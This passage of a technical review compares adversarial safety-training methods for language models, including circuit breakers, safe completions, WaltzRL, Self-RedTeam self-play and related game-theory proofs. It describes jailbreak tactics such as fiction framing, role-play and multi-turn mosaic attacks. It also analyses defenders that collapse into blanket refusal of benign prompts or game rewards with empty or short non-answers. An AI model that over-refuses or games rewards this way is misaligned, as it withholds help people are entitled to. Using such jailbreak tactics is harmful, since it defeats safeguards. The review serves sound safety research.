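LLM-LAT made both models much safer. The Llama model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, so it had not learned to refuse everything. XSTest's short, direct questions may look more like the harmful requests in LLM-LAT's training data than WildJailbreak's prompts do. The pattern was reversed in *WildTeaming at Scale*, where the harmful-only model did well on XSTest and badly on WildJailbreak, so a defender can pass either test while failing the other.

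The disturbances themselves may also make a model refuse more prompts. They push the activations for a harmful prompt toward a state in which the model would comply, and the model is then trained to refuse from that state. If the disturbances are too large, some of these states could overlap with those of benign prompts. This explanation is untested, but it would fit Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that the method is hard to tune and that the dataset, layers and disturbance size all matter.

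The gap between 99.8% and 0.4% has several possible causes. The starting models (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and the benign prompts differ slightly, and Sheshadri and colleagues detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss unusual ones. Liu and colleagues were testing latent adversarial training as a rival to their own method, and they say it is sensitive to the choice of layers. Their result shows that latent adversarial training can make a defender collapse, but not that it always does.

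### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop harmful answers without training the model against any particular attack. Their method uses two losses. A *rerouting loss* changes the model's internal representations of harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. A *retain loss* keeps its representations of benign text close to the original. During training, the weight shifts from the rerouting loss to the retain loss.

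In their own tests, the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and MT-Bench scores barely changed. On a sample of real user conversations, the model's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, nearly three times the original rate but still far from collapse.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, circuit breakers preserved compliance on XSTest but barely improved Qwen's safety. Liu and colleagues call the gains on Llama modest, which seems too harsh. Llama's harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks fell by more than half, and on HarmBench's attacks the circuit-breaker model gave fewer harmful responses (10.5%) than the model trained with their full method (13.8%).

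The XSTest result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the data for the retain loss. If Liu and colleagues used the published recipe, they trained the circuit-breaker models on the test. The fall from 98.4% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak's benign prompts is probably a better guide to how much circuit breakers increase over-refusal in Llama.

### Benign data near the boundary

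The obvious remedy for blanket refusal is to add benign prompts and reward the defender for answering them. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained a defender alone on fixed prompts, half of them benign. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on XSTest rose from 92.4% to 98.4%, so it did not collapse into blanket refusal.

But the answers got worse, as they did under simultaneous training. In the same kind of run, the AlpacaEval score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 22.51. Liu and colleagues raised it to 35.50, recovering most of the drop, by also training the model to imitate the original model's answers to benign prompts. This extra training acts as a *retention loss*, a term that penalises the model for losing abilities, but it can also preserve weaknesses. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained with it gave harmful responses to 32.8% of jailbreaks that ask a model to play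 an unrestricted character, compared with 18.6% without it.

The kind of benign data matters too. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B defender in two stages. The first stage used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only. Complying earned 0 and any refusal earned at least 0.55, with a bonus for refusals that gave an explanation or pointed to something constructive. The researchers argued that this stage did not need benign prompts because they trained only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model, and kept the original weights frozen. That is weak protection against blanket refusal, since the adapter still changes what the model writes. Liu and colleagues also describe LLM-LAT as adapter-based, and it collapsed in their tests.

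The second stage was supervised training on refusals balanced with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The finished CHASE defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, less than half the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the same starting model. The defender's MT-Bench score also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50.

The defender refused most questions involving fiction. It answered only 16% of questions about fictional characters' private details and 8% of harmless questions set in games or stories, compared with 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of requests for definitions. CHASE's attacker had learned to hide harmful requests in fiction, and the defender learned to refuse fiction in response, which comes close to blanket refusal for someone writing a crime novel. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend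 this as a reasonable tradeoff because most jailbreaks shared online use some form of pretence, but they concede that the defender judges requests by their framing and not by what the user wants.

Alpaca's prompts could not prevent this collapse because they are so unlike the attacks. A defender can learn to answer ordinary instructions and refuse anything dramatic, and still score perfectly on both the benign and harmful halves of the data. The benign half therefore needs prompts in the same style as the harmful half, and so does the data for a retention loss. A model can stay close to its original behaviour on everyday conversations and still refuse a question about killing a Python process.

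### Setting a floor under helpfulness

Designers can also treat helpfulness as a constraint. They set a minimum and let training improve safety only while the defender stays above it. A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, enforces the minimum by acting as an adjustable price. Training maximises

safety + λ × (helpfulness − minimum)

and λ rises whenever helpfulness is below the minimum and falls whenever it is above.

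Suppose a defender can choose among three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Answer carefully | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Refuse everything | 1.00 | 0 |

When λ is 0, refusing everything earns the highest reward. Careful answering, the intended policy, earns more than refusing once 0.90 + 0.80λ exceeds 1.00, which happens when λ is above 0.125. Answering freely earns the most only when λ is above 3, so the intended policy is optimal over a wide range of values of λ.

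If λ is adjusted during training, it will not necessarily stay in that range. Suppose the minimum helpfulness is 0.70 and each update changes λ by a tenth of the shortfall or surplus. Starting from 0, λ rises by 0.07 each time the defender refuses everything, so after two updates it reaches 0.14 and careful answering becomes the best policy. Helpfulness is then 0.80, which is above the minimum, so λ falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 0.125 and refusing everything becomes the best policy again. The cycle then repeats, with one update of blanket refusal for every seven of careful answering. On average, helpfulness is exactly 0.70 and safety is 0.9125. This is the optimum of the problem as stated, because the defender trades all helpfulness above the minimum for safety. A designer who wants careful answers all the time has to set the minimum at 0.80.

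Average helpfulness can also hide refusals concentrated on one kind of prompt. If only 5% of prompts are harmless but look alarming, a defender can refuse all of them and lose just 0.04 of average helpfulness. Any minimum on helpfulness would have to apply to those prompts separately. The score must also measure whether an answer is useful, because non-answers will pass if it only checks for refusals.

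The best-known constrained method, Safe RLHF (2023), instead puts the limit on harm. As Yuan and colleagues summarise it, the method treats safety as a cost under a Lagrangian constraint, so training maximises helpfulness within that limit. In the example, if harm is defined as 1 minus safety and limited to 0.10, careful answering is the best policy, because refusing more often would only reduce helpfulness. A stricter limit brings refusal back. At 0.05, the best policy is to answer carefully half the time and refuse the other half, and at 0 the defender must refuse everything.

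### Scoring the answer, not the refusal

OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, which Yuan and colleagues describe and which the company used for GPT-5, bases the reward on how safe and helpful the response is instead of whether the model was right to refuse. One grader scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so it also earns 0.1. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details could score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, and earn 0.6. (These scores are invented.) But under CHASE's rule for harmful prompts, even a curt refusal earns at least 0.55. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why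 the model cannot answer, or a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy compared them on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, although the two differ in many other ways.

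| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The failures were also less serious. In a separate test on questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, safety fell slightly in the controlled experiment on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues expect the added failures to be mostly milder ones.

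Some of the measured gain in helpfulness comes from how responses are scored. On the four-point scale used for automatic grading, a hard refusal scores 1 and a response with general safety advice scores 2. Safe completions gained more than a full point on malicious prompts, where users mostly should not get what they asked for. Human reviewers also preferred the new responses, so the scale does not explain the whole gain.

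The weak point is giving credit for indirect help. A defender could respond to a harmless question by thoughtfully explaining why it must be careful and offering alternatives, and earn a good helpfulness score without answering the question. The results show no sign of this, since helpfulness on benign prompts rose slightly, but those prompts came from ordinary users rather than from an attacker trained to find the grader's mistakes.

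*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### A second agent that gives feedback

Another approach, WaltzRL, adds a second model to help the defender. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train a *conversation agent*, which answers the user, and a *feedback agent*, which reads the answer before the user sees it. If the feedback agent marks the answer as unsafe or as an unnecessary refusal, it writes advice and the conversation agent tries again. The common safety filter, by contrast, replaces any suspicious answer with a refusal, so it can only add refusals.

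The conversation agent receives a reward of 1 for a response that is both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent receives the change in that reward between the first answer and the revised one, which is +1 if its advice fixes a bad answer, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if nothing changes. It receives this reward only if it also labelled the first answer correctly. Both agents gain from the same result, so neither gains by defeating the other.

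Zhang and colleagues started both agents from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's attacks and on OR-Bench, a set of benign prompts that models tend to refuse.

| System | Unsafe responses (WildJailbreak) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original model with safety filter | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Single model trained on the conversation agent's reward | 13.2% | 11.9% |
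| The same single model with safety filter | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

Most of the improvement in over-refusal came without the feedback agent. A single model's over-refusal rate fell from 45.3% to 11.9% when it was trained with the same reward, which has a term for over-refusal, on data that included borderline benign prompts. The feedback agent mainly reduced unsafe responses further, without the extra refusals that a filter caused.

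The content of the feedback mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the feedback with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, over-refusal was 28.2%. They suggest that a model needs reasons before it will answer a prompt that looks risky. Training only the feedback agent, with the conversation agent frozen, left over-refusal at 22.4%.

WaltzRL requires developers to run two models, although the feedback agent triggered revisions on only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. The reward also has a familiar gap, because a safe non-answer to a benign prompt is not a refusal and so earns 1. The system scored 35.3 on AlpacaEval, against 37.2 for the original model, which suggests that non-answers did not become common on everyday instructions. For borderline prompts, Zhang and colleagues report only refusal rates, which do not count non-answers.

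Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both agents to succeed. They tested this on fixed sets of prompts and did not train an attacker against the pair. Their training prompts came from two of the collections they tested on, WildJailbreak and OR-Bench.

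## Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides, rewarded for correct refusals

Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, rewards much the same things as WaltzRL, safety and avoiding over-refusal, but it trains an attacker against the defender at the same time. One model plays both roles, an arrangement called *self-play*. The model's instructions assign its role, and updates from both roles change the same parameters.

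Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles because two models would need about twice the memory, and because a defender that faces its own attacks should correct its own weaknesses rather than overfit to another model's attacks. Paulus and colleagues object that shared parameters entangle the two roles' objectives, so the attacker may even refuse to attack.

### One training step

The seeds are plain prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, so the defender receives equal numbers of plain harmful, plain benign, rewritten harmful and rewritten benign prompts. The attacker must turn a harmful seed into a stealthier prompt that is still harmful, and a benign seed into a harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak.

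Both roles reason in private before they act, and only the public part of each output goes to the other player and the judge. The attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can work out the real intent behind a strange prompt before it replies.

The training code then turns WildGuard's three labels into a reward for each role and subtracts the KL penalty. It rescales the results by subtracting the role's average over the batch and dividing by the role's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to rescale each role separately, probably because one player is usually winning. With a pooled average, training would reinforce almost everything the winner wrote and discourage almost everything the loser wrote, including its better attempts.

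The update rule is REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that compares each output with the rest of the batch and not with other outputs for the same input. (Paulus and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as using GRPO with a judge that gives numerical scores, which does not match the original paper.)

### The four rewards

Two of the rewards are zero-sum, so the attacker receives the negative of what the defender receives. Under the *harm reward*, the defender receives +r_harm for a harmless response and −r_harm for a harmful one. Under the *refusal reward*, it receives +r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a benign one, and −r_refusal for refusing a benign prompt or not refusing a harmful one.

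The other two rewards enforce the game's rules. A *format reward* goes to each role for separating its hidden reasoning from its public answer. A *revision-faithfulness reward* is positive for the attacker if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or benign, as the seed, and negative if the labels differ. Neither gives the opponent an equal and opposite reward, so the full game is not strictly zero-sum, and the theorem about safe equilibria applies to a simpler game than the one the model plays.

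The paper gives the rewards as symbols without values. If r_harm and r_refusal are both 1 and the format reward is left out, the defender earns the following.

| Response | Prompt labelled harmful | Prompt labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |
| Harmless response that is not a refusal | 0 | 2 |

The column depends on the label of the rewritten prompt, not of the seed. The defender earns 2 for answering if the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question, and 2 for refusing if the attacker turns a benign seed into a harmful request. The attacker therefore cannot earn the over-refusal reward by provoking a justified refusal.

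### When answering pays

Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and answering a harmful prompt always does harm. A defender that refuses everything earns 2 on the harmful half and 0 on the benign half, for an average of 1. One that answers everything earns −2 on the harmful half and 2 on the benign half, for an average of 0. One that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. Refusing everything therefore scores better than answering everything, but a defender that refuses everything can still gain a full point by learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

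The same numbers give the best choice for a single doubtful prompt. Let p be the chance that the prompt is harmful. The expected rewards are

refusing: p(r_harm + r_refusal) + (1 − p)(r_harm − r_refusal)

answering: −p(r_harm + r_refusal) + (1 − p)(r_harm + r_refusal)

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2(1 − p) r_refusal − 2p(r_harm + r_refusal), which is positive only when

p < r_refusal / (r_harm + 2 r_refusal)

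With both rewards at 1, the defender should answer only if the chance of harm is below one third. Halving the refusal reward, r_refusal, lowers the threshold to a quarter, and doubling it raises the threshold to two fifths. The threshold never exceeds one half, however large the refusal reward is. If the refusal reward is zero, the threshold is zero, so answering is never strictly better than refusing, even when the prompt is certainly benign.

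The assumption that answering a harmful prompt always does harm is pessimistic. If half of the answers are too vague or incompetent to do harm, the threshold with equal rewards rises from one third to two fifths.

The refusal reward also makes answering a benign prompt the better policy when the judge wrongly flags one in ten such answers. Under a harm reward alone, that error rate is enough to make refusal better. With the refusal reward, answering a prompt that is certainly benign earns 1.8 on average, and refusing earns 0.

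But the threshold causes a problem for rewritten prompts. Half of them are harmful, which is above the one-third threshold, so a defender that cannot tell a disguised harmful prompt from a benign one written to look like a jailbreak should refuse both. If it judges plain prompts correctly, this policy earns 2 on three of the four groups and 0 on benign rewritten prompts, for an average of 1.5. Raising the refusal reward would not help, since the threshold cannot exceed one half. The designer would have to make more than two thirds of the rewritten prompts benign, or give the defender a better way to tell the two kinds apart.

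### Safety gains, and a partial collapse

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, compares the training methods on four models. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak's attacks that drew a harmful response. The last column shows the results when training also includes the original model's answers to benign prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Defender trained alone | Self-play | Self-play with imitation |
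|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 51.6% | 33.4% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 56.4% | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.2% | 14.4% | 19.2% |

Self-play was better than training the defender alone in every case. (The 2026 version's figures for the 14-billion-parameter model differ slightly.) The advantage was sometimes smaller. Llama gave harmful responses to 14.3% of HarmBench's attacks when trained alone and to 12.3% after self-play.

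Liu and colleagues also tested the models on attacks spread over several messages, although the models had trained only on single prompts. Across 50 harmful behaviours, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 76% to 42%. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four behaviours.

Llama became safer but also refused more benign prompts. In the 2025 version, it answered 98.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts before training and 83.2% after self-play. In the 2026 version, a Llama model trained by self-play without hidden reasoning answered only 52.8% of those prompts, though it answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts.

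This is close to the policy the arithmetic predicts for a defender that cannot tell rewritten prompts apart. It handles plain questions well and refuses much of what resembles a jailbreak. In the 2025 version, the corresponding model gave harmful responses to 0.9% of WildJailbreak's attacks, so anyone who looked only at attack success and XSTest would have picked it as the best model in the set.

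Liu and colleagues conclude that private reasoning reduces over-refusal, and it clearly did for Llama. The three Qwen models did not need it, since they still answered between 92% and 96% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts after self-play training without it. They may already have been able to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, or Llama may have started closer to refusing. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

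### Non-answers that pass the refusal label

The break-even calculation compares answering with refusing, but the defender can also give a non-answer. This earns the full 2 on a benign prompt, the same as a good answer, and 0 on a harmful prompt, because it is harmless but should have been a refusal. With both rewards at 1, the expected rewards are 2p for refusing, 2 − 4p for answering and 2 − 2p for a non-answer.

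| Chance that the prompt is harmful | Refusal | Real answer | Non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

A non-answer's expected reward is never lower than a real answer's, and it is higher whenever there is any chance that the prompt is harmful. A defender that refused every harmful prompt and gave empty replies to all the others would earn 2, the same as a perfect defender. The refusal reward therefore keeps blanket refusal from being the best policy, but refusing harmful prompts and giving empty replies to the rest still ties for best. A classifier that counts evasive replies as refusals would catch some of these replies, but would miss those that are merely thin or off the point.

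Paulus and colleagues' point about gibberish in zero-sum games applies only weakly to Self-RedTeam. Under its labels, a garbled reply to a benign prompt counts as harmless compliance, so the defender earns 2 and the attacker loses. A garbled reply to a harmful prompt gives both players 0, which is better for the attacker than a refusal but well short of a win.

Harmful prompts have the reverse problem, because a safe partial answer, the kind that safe-completion training encourages, earns 0 while a flat refusal earns 2. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the attacker asks for a fraudulent recruitment scheme and the defender replies with advice on how to recognise one. They call this a helpful refusal, but the defender earns 2 if WildGuard classifies the reply as a refusal and 0 if it does not.

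The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is the clearest case for judging whether the trained defenders drifted toward non-answers. After self-play, it still answered XSTest's safe prompts but did much worse on AlpacaEval. The 2026 results for its variants narrow down the cause.

| Training | Hidden reasoning | Imitation data | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 36.91 |
| Defender alone | Yes | No | 22.51 |
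| Defender alone | Yes | Yes | 35.50 |
| Self-play | Yes | No | 20.99 |
| Self-play | Yes | Yes | 38.09 |
| Self-play | No | No | 37.73 |

The drop in score came with the hidden-reasoning format. The refusal reward cannot be the whole cause, because self-play without hidden reasoning used the same reward and the score did not fall. The learning attacker is not the cause either, because the score fell almost as far when the defender trained alone. The 2025 version shows the same pattern in all four models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 35.03 to 14.93 with hidden reasoning and only to 32.73 without it.

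In the 2025 experiments on a Llama model with its refusal behaviour already removed, self-play with hidden reasoning cut the average AlpacaEval answer from 2,333 characters to 582. Self-play without hidden reasoning cut it only to 2,069. This suggests that the model learned to put its reasoning in the hidden text and give short answers. Its knowledge was intact, since its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU was 62.4% both before and after training.

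Most of these answers were short rather than empty, so the experiments do not show the extreme case in the table above. They do show that the reward did not prevent a large loss of quality once something else had triggered it. The reward may also cause some loss by itself. In the same Llama experiment, the AlpacaEval score fell from 19.22 to 13.73 without hidden reasoning and to 10.51 with it.

### Repairing the answers with imitation

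The game has no reward for good conversation, so Liu and colleagues added supervised training for it. In the 2025 version, they collected 30,000 harmless prompts, half from WildJailbreak and half from a set of general requests, and had the starting model answer them. In a fresh session, they gave the model each prompt with its answer and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to that answer. They filtered out harmful answers and wrong refusals, then trained on the remaining examples in the same update as the game rewards.

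This acts as a retention loss. On AlpacaEval, where the drop was largest, the Qwen model's score recovered to slightly above where it began. Recovery was less complete on IFEval, which uses a program rather than a judge's taste to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The model scored 0.804 before training, 0.691 after self-play and 0.743 with the imitation data, which restored a little under half of the drop.

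In the 2026 results, the repair also raised the rate of harmful responses to WildJailbreak's attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%, still half the untrained model's rate. As with the defender trained alone, imitation probably preserves some of the original model's weaknesses.

The size of this effect is uncertain because results vary between runs. In the 2025 experiments, eight checkpoints of the same method gave harmful responses to an average of 24.0% of WildJailbreak's attacks, plus or minus 8.1 points, and answered 80.6% of the benign prompts, plus or minus 7.1. A ten-point difference between two models is not much larger than these variations. The effect is more believable because its direction was the same for all four models in the safety table. But for the Llama model with its refusals removed, the imitation data lowered harmful responses from 53.6% to 24.0%.

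### Why an attacker trained alone drifts

The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept the seed's label in only about 60% of its rewrites, despite the faithfulness reward. The attacker's payoffs show why penalizing label changes may not be enough. They are listed below with every reward set to 1 and the format reward left out. "Complies" means a harmful answer to a harmful prompt or a harmless answer to a benign one.

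| Rewrite | Defender refuses | Defender complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed, still harmful | −1 | 3 |
| Harmful seed, turned benign | −1 | −3 |
| Benign seed, still benign | 1 | −1 |
| Benign seed, turned harmful | −3 | 1 |

The attacker never gains by drifting from a harmful seed. Scoring from a benign seed without drifting is harder, because the attacker has to make the defender refuse an innocent request. If the defender answers nearly everything, it is easier for the attacker to turn the benign seed into a harmful one and accept the penalty.

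Suppose the fixed defender complies with 90% of harmful prompts and refuses 5% of benign ones. A faithful rewrite of a benign seed then earns the attacker −0.9 on average, and a rewrite that turns the seed harmful earns 0.6. If training cuts the defender's compliance with harmful prompts to 25%, the harmful rewrite earns −2, and the attacker does better to stay faithful. With these numbers, drift earns the attacker more only while the defender complies with more than 52.5% of harmful prompts. Self-play moves the defender below that threshold, while a fixed defender stays at 90%.

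By this account, the unfaithful rewrites should be mostly benign seeds that turned harmful. If the attacker converted every benign seed and kept every harmful one, the faithful share would be 50%, and the 2025 version reports about 50%. In that version, the attacker trained alone also kept returning to disinformation campaigns, whatever the subject of the seed. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The attacker's instructions may also have contributed, because for benign seeds they specify a harmless prompt but define a harmful response as a win.

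A larger faithfulness reward would remove the incentive to convert benign seeds. If it is at least r_harm + r_refusal, which is 2 in this example, the attacker never gets more reward for converting a benign seed than for keeping it benign, even against a defender that answers everything.

This kind of drift also matters because it changes the defender's mix of prompts. If every benign seed that the attacker rewrites becomes harmful, three quarters of the defender's prompts are harmful. Blanket refusal then earns 1.5 on average instead of 1, which halves what the defender can gain by telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Without the plain benign prompts, every prompt would be harmful and blanket refusal would earn the maximum.

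The faithfulness check is also weaker than its name suggests because it compares labels, not meanings. One benign seed was a question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the attacker rewrote it as a question about which cryptic prophecy had set off the civil war. Both questions are harmless, so the rewrite counts as faithful, although a good answer to the second would be of little use to someone asking the first. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how many rewrites kept the seed's intent.

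### One tactic, and the disguises that earn nothing

To measure how much the attackers repeated themselves, Liu and colleagues sampled about 250 attacks from late in training and had GPT-4o label each with its main tactic from a list of 35. The attacker trained alone wrapped the request in a detailed story or setting as its main tactic in 86.3% of attacks. The self-play attacker did so in 27.6%, and most of its other attacks used softened wording, implied harm or claims of a moral purpose.

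Such a distribution is often summarized by the number of equally used tactics that would give the same entropy. This number was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play, which is a real improvement but still a small part of the list. Some of the variety is hidden, however, because each attack is forced into a single category.

The refusal and faithfulness rewards also limit which disguises the attacker can learn, since both depend on WildGuard's label for the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt benign, and the defender gives an answer that WildGuard labels harmful. The defender is penalized for the harmful answer but rewarded for not refusing, for a total of 0. The attacker also gets 0 from the contest, then loses 1 for changing the label. Its total of −1 is the same as if the defender had refused.

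The defender has no incentive to refuse such a prompt either, since refusing would earn 0. Training therefore favours disguises that fool the defender but not the classifier, and it gives the defender little useful practice against disguises that fool both.

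## Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play: blanket refusal as an equilibrium and the cost of shared parameters

Self-RedTeam comes with a proof that its defender is safe at equilibrium. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the proof. They also argue that one set of weights cannot learn to attack and defend without weakening both skills. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps Self-RedTeam's game but gives each role separate weights.

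### Safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified game in which the defender receives a payoff r between −1 and 1 and the attacker receives −r. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns 0 or more, depending on its quality. A plain refusal is safe but low-quality, so it always earns 0. Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt earns at least 0 and is therefore safe.

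The proof relies on refusals receiving a reward of 0. If the equilibrium defender answered some prompt harmfully, an attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender's reward to −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything.

This argument assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses. Suppose that on some prompt the defender gives a good answer worth 1 half the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other half, for an average of 0. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with another prompt, it gains nothing by sending this one. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include a defender that is unsafe half the time on a prompt the attacker never sends.

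*MAGIC* closes this gap by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, a stricter condition that also covers prompts the attacker never sends. Its theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback worth at least 0, so the best available response is also worth at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a response worth less than the best one, it could raise its average by giving the best one instead. In equilibrium, every response it gives is therefore worth as much as the best one, and none is unsafe. In the example, the defender would have to drop the harmful half of its answers.

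### Two defenders with the same score

Neither theorem determines how useful the defender is. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the game Liu and colleagues analysed has an equilibrium in which the defender always refuses and another in which it behaves ideally. A game with two prompts shows why. Answering the harmful prompt earns the defender −1, answering the benign one earns 1, and refusing either earns 0.

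| Defender's policy | Harmful prompt only | Benign prompt only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer both | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the harmful prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuse only the benign prompt | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose the attacker sends only the harmful prompt. A defender that refuses both prompts earns 0, and no other policy earns more. The attacker cannot gain by switching to the benign prompt, because this defender earns 0 on that prompt too, so the pair is an equilibrium. The ideal defender, which refuses only the harmful prompt, is also in equilibrium with this attacker, because the attacker would lose 1 by sending the benign prompt instead.

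Both equilibria have a value of 0 and would produce the same game logs, in which the attacker always sends a harmful prompt and the defender refuses. The defenders differ only on the benign prompt, which the attacker never sends. Defenders that answer the benign prompt 10% or 60% of the time are also in equilibrium with this attacker. All of these defenders earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on the reference model and on how much learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the defender refuse benign ones.

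The general proof has the same structure. La Malfa and colleagues define malicious prompts as those on which no safe response earns more than 0. Against an ideal defender, the attacker sends only these, since any other prompt would give the defender a positive reward. Against a defender that always refuses, every prompt gives the attacker the same reward, so it does no better by sending anything other than malicious prompts.

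Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play also limits the attacker to policies close to a reference attack policy, on the grounds that training keeps an attacker near its starting point. If two attacker policies differ by at most d in the probability they give to any set of prompts, a given defender's payoff against them differs by at most 2d. This bound still allows the defender a small gain from answering, which is enough to break the equilibrium. If the attacker sends the benign prompt 1% of the time, the ideal defender earns 0.01 and blanket refusal earns 0. The proof therefore has to assume that the nearby attacker never gives the defender a chance of a positive payoff. Blanket refusal is an equilibrium of this game only if the attacker never sends the benign prompt.

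### What rules out blanket refusal

Designers can make sure that benign prompts appear. If half the seeds are benign, as in Self-RedTeam, and the attacker keeps their intent, blanket refusal earns 0 and the ideal defender earns 0.5 (last column of the table). Even if the attacker turned every benign seed it received into a harmful request, the ideal defender would still earn 0.25 from the benign prompts that Self-RedTeam sends straight to it.

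MAGIC's subgame-perfect equilibrium also excludes blanket refusal, without any assumption about the seeds. The defender must have a best response to the benign prompt even if it never receives that prompt, and answering earns 1 while refusing earns 0. The exclusion holds only if a good answer to a benign prompt earns more than a refusal. If the payoff measured only harmlessness, all safe responses would earn the same, and a defender that always refused would also satisfy MAGIC's theorem. MAGIC's actual reward meets the condition because it penalises refusals of benign requests.

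Still, an equilibrium concept only describes where training might end. A defender gets no reward, and so no update, from a prompt it never receives. MAGIC also draws half of its training queries from benign requests, which give the defender the incentive to answer during training.

Some designs do fit the game that La Malfa and colleagues criticise. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains a single model in both roles, with a judge that scores responses from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the prohibited request). The attacker's reward rises with this score and the defender's falls. The paper argues that its zero-sum reward prevents degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once, but this argument does not cover blanket refusal, which gives the defender its maximum reward and the attacker its minimum.

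La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, propose a different objective, which considers only defenders that never fail on a malicious interaction and selects the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case. In the two-prompt game, the defender that refuses both prompts and the ideal defender both qualify, but the ideal one is selected because its worst-case helpfulness is 1 rather than 0. Two of Self-RedTeam's creators, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, are co-authors, so they and the method's critics now agree that a safety-only game rewards blanket refusal.

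But requiring zero failures can make blanket refusal optimal again. *Reflections and Fragments* studies *mosaic attacks*, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces over several turns. The same question can be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful request in another. A defender that sees only the current message must refuse it in both to guarantee zero failures. If every useful benign conversation depends on such a question, this defender's worst-case helpfulness is 0, no better than blanket refusal. The paper proposes a "watchman", a running record of relevant facts from earlier turns, although an exact one may need exponentially many states.

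### The reward Self-RedTeam really uses

The always-refuse proof applies to the payoff in Self-RedTeam's theorem, but Liu and colleagues trained with a different reward. When both values in the training reward are 1, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful prompt or harmlessly answering a benign one, but 0 for refusing a benign one.

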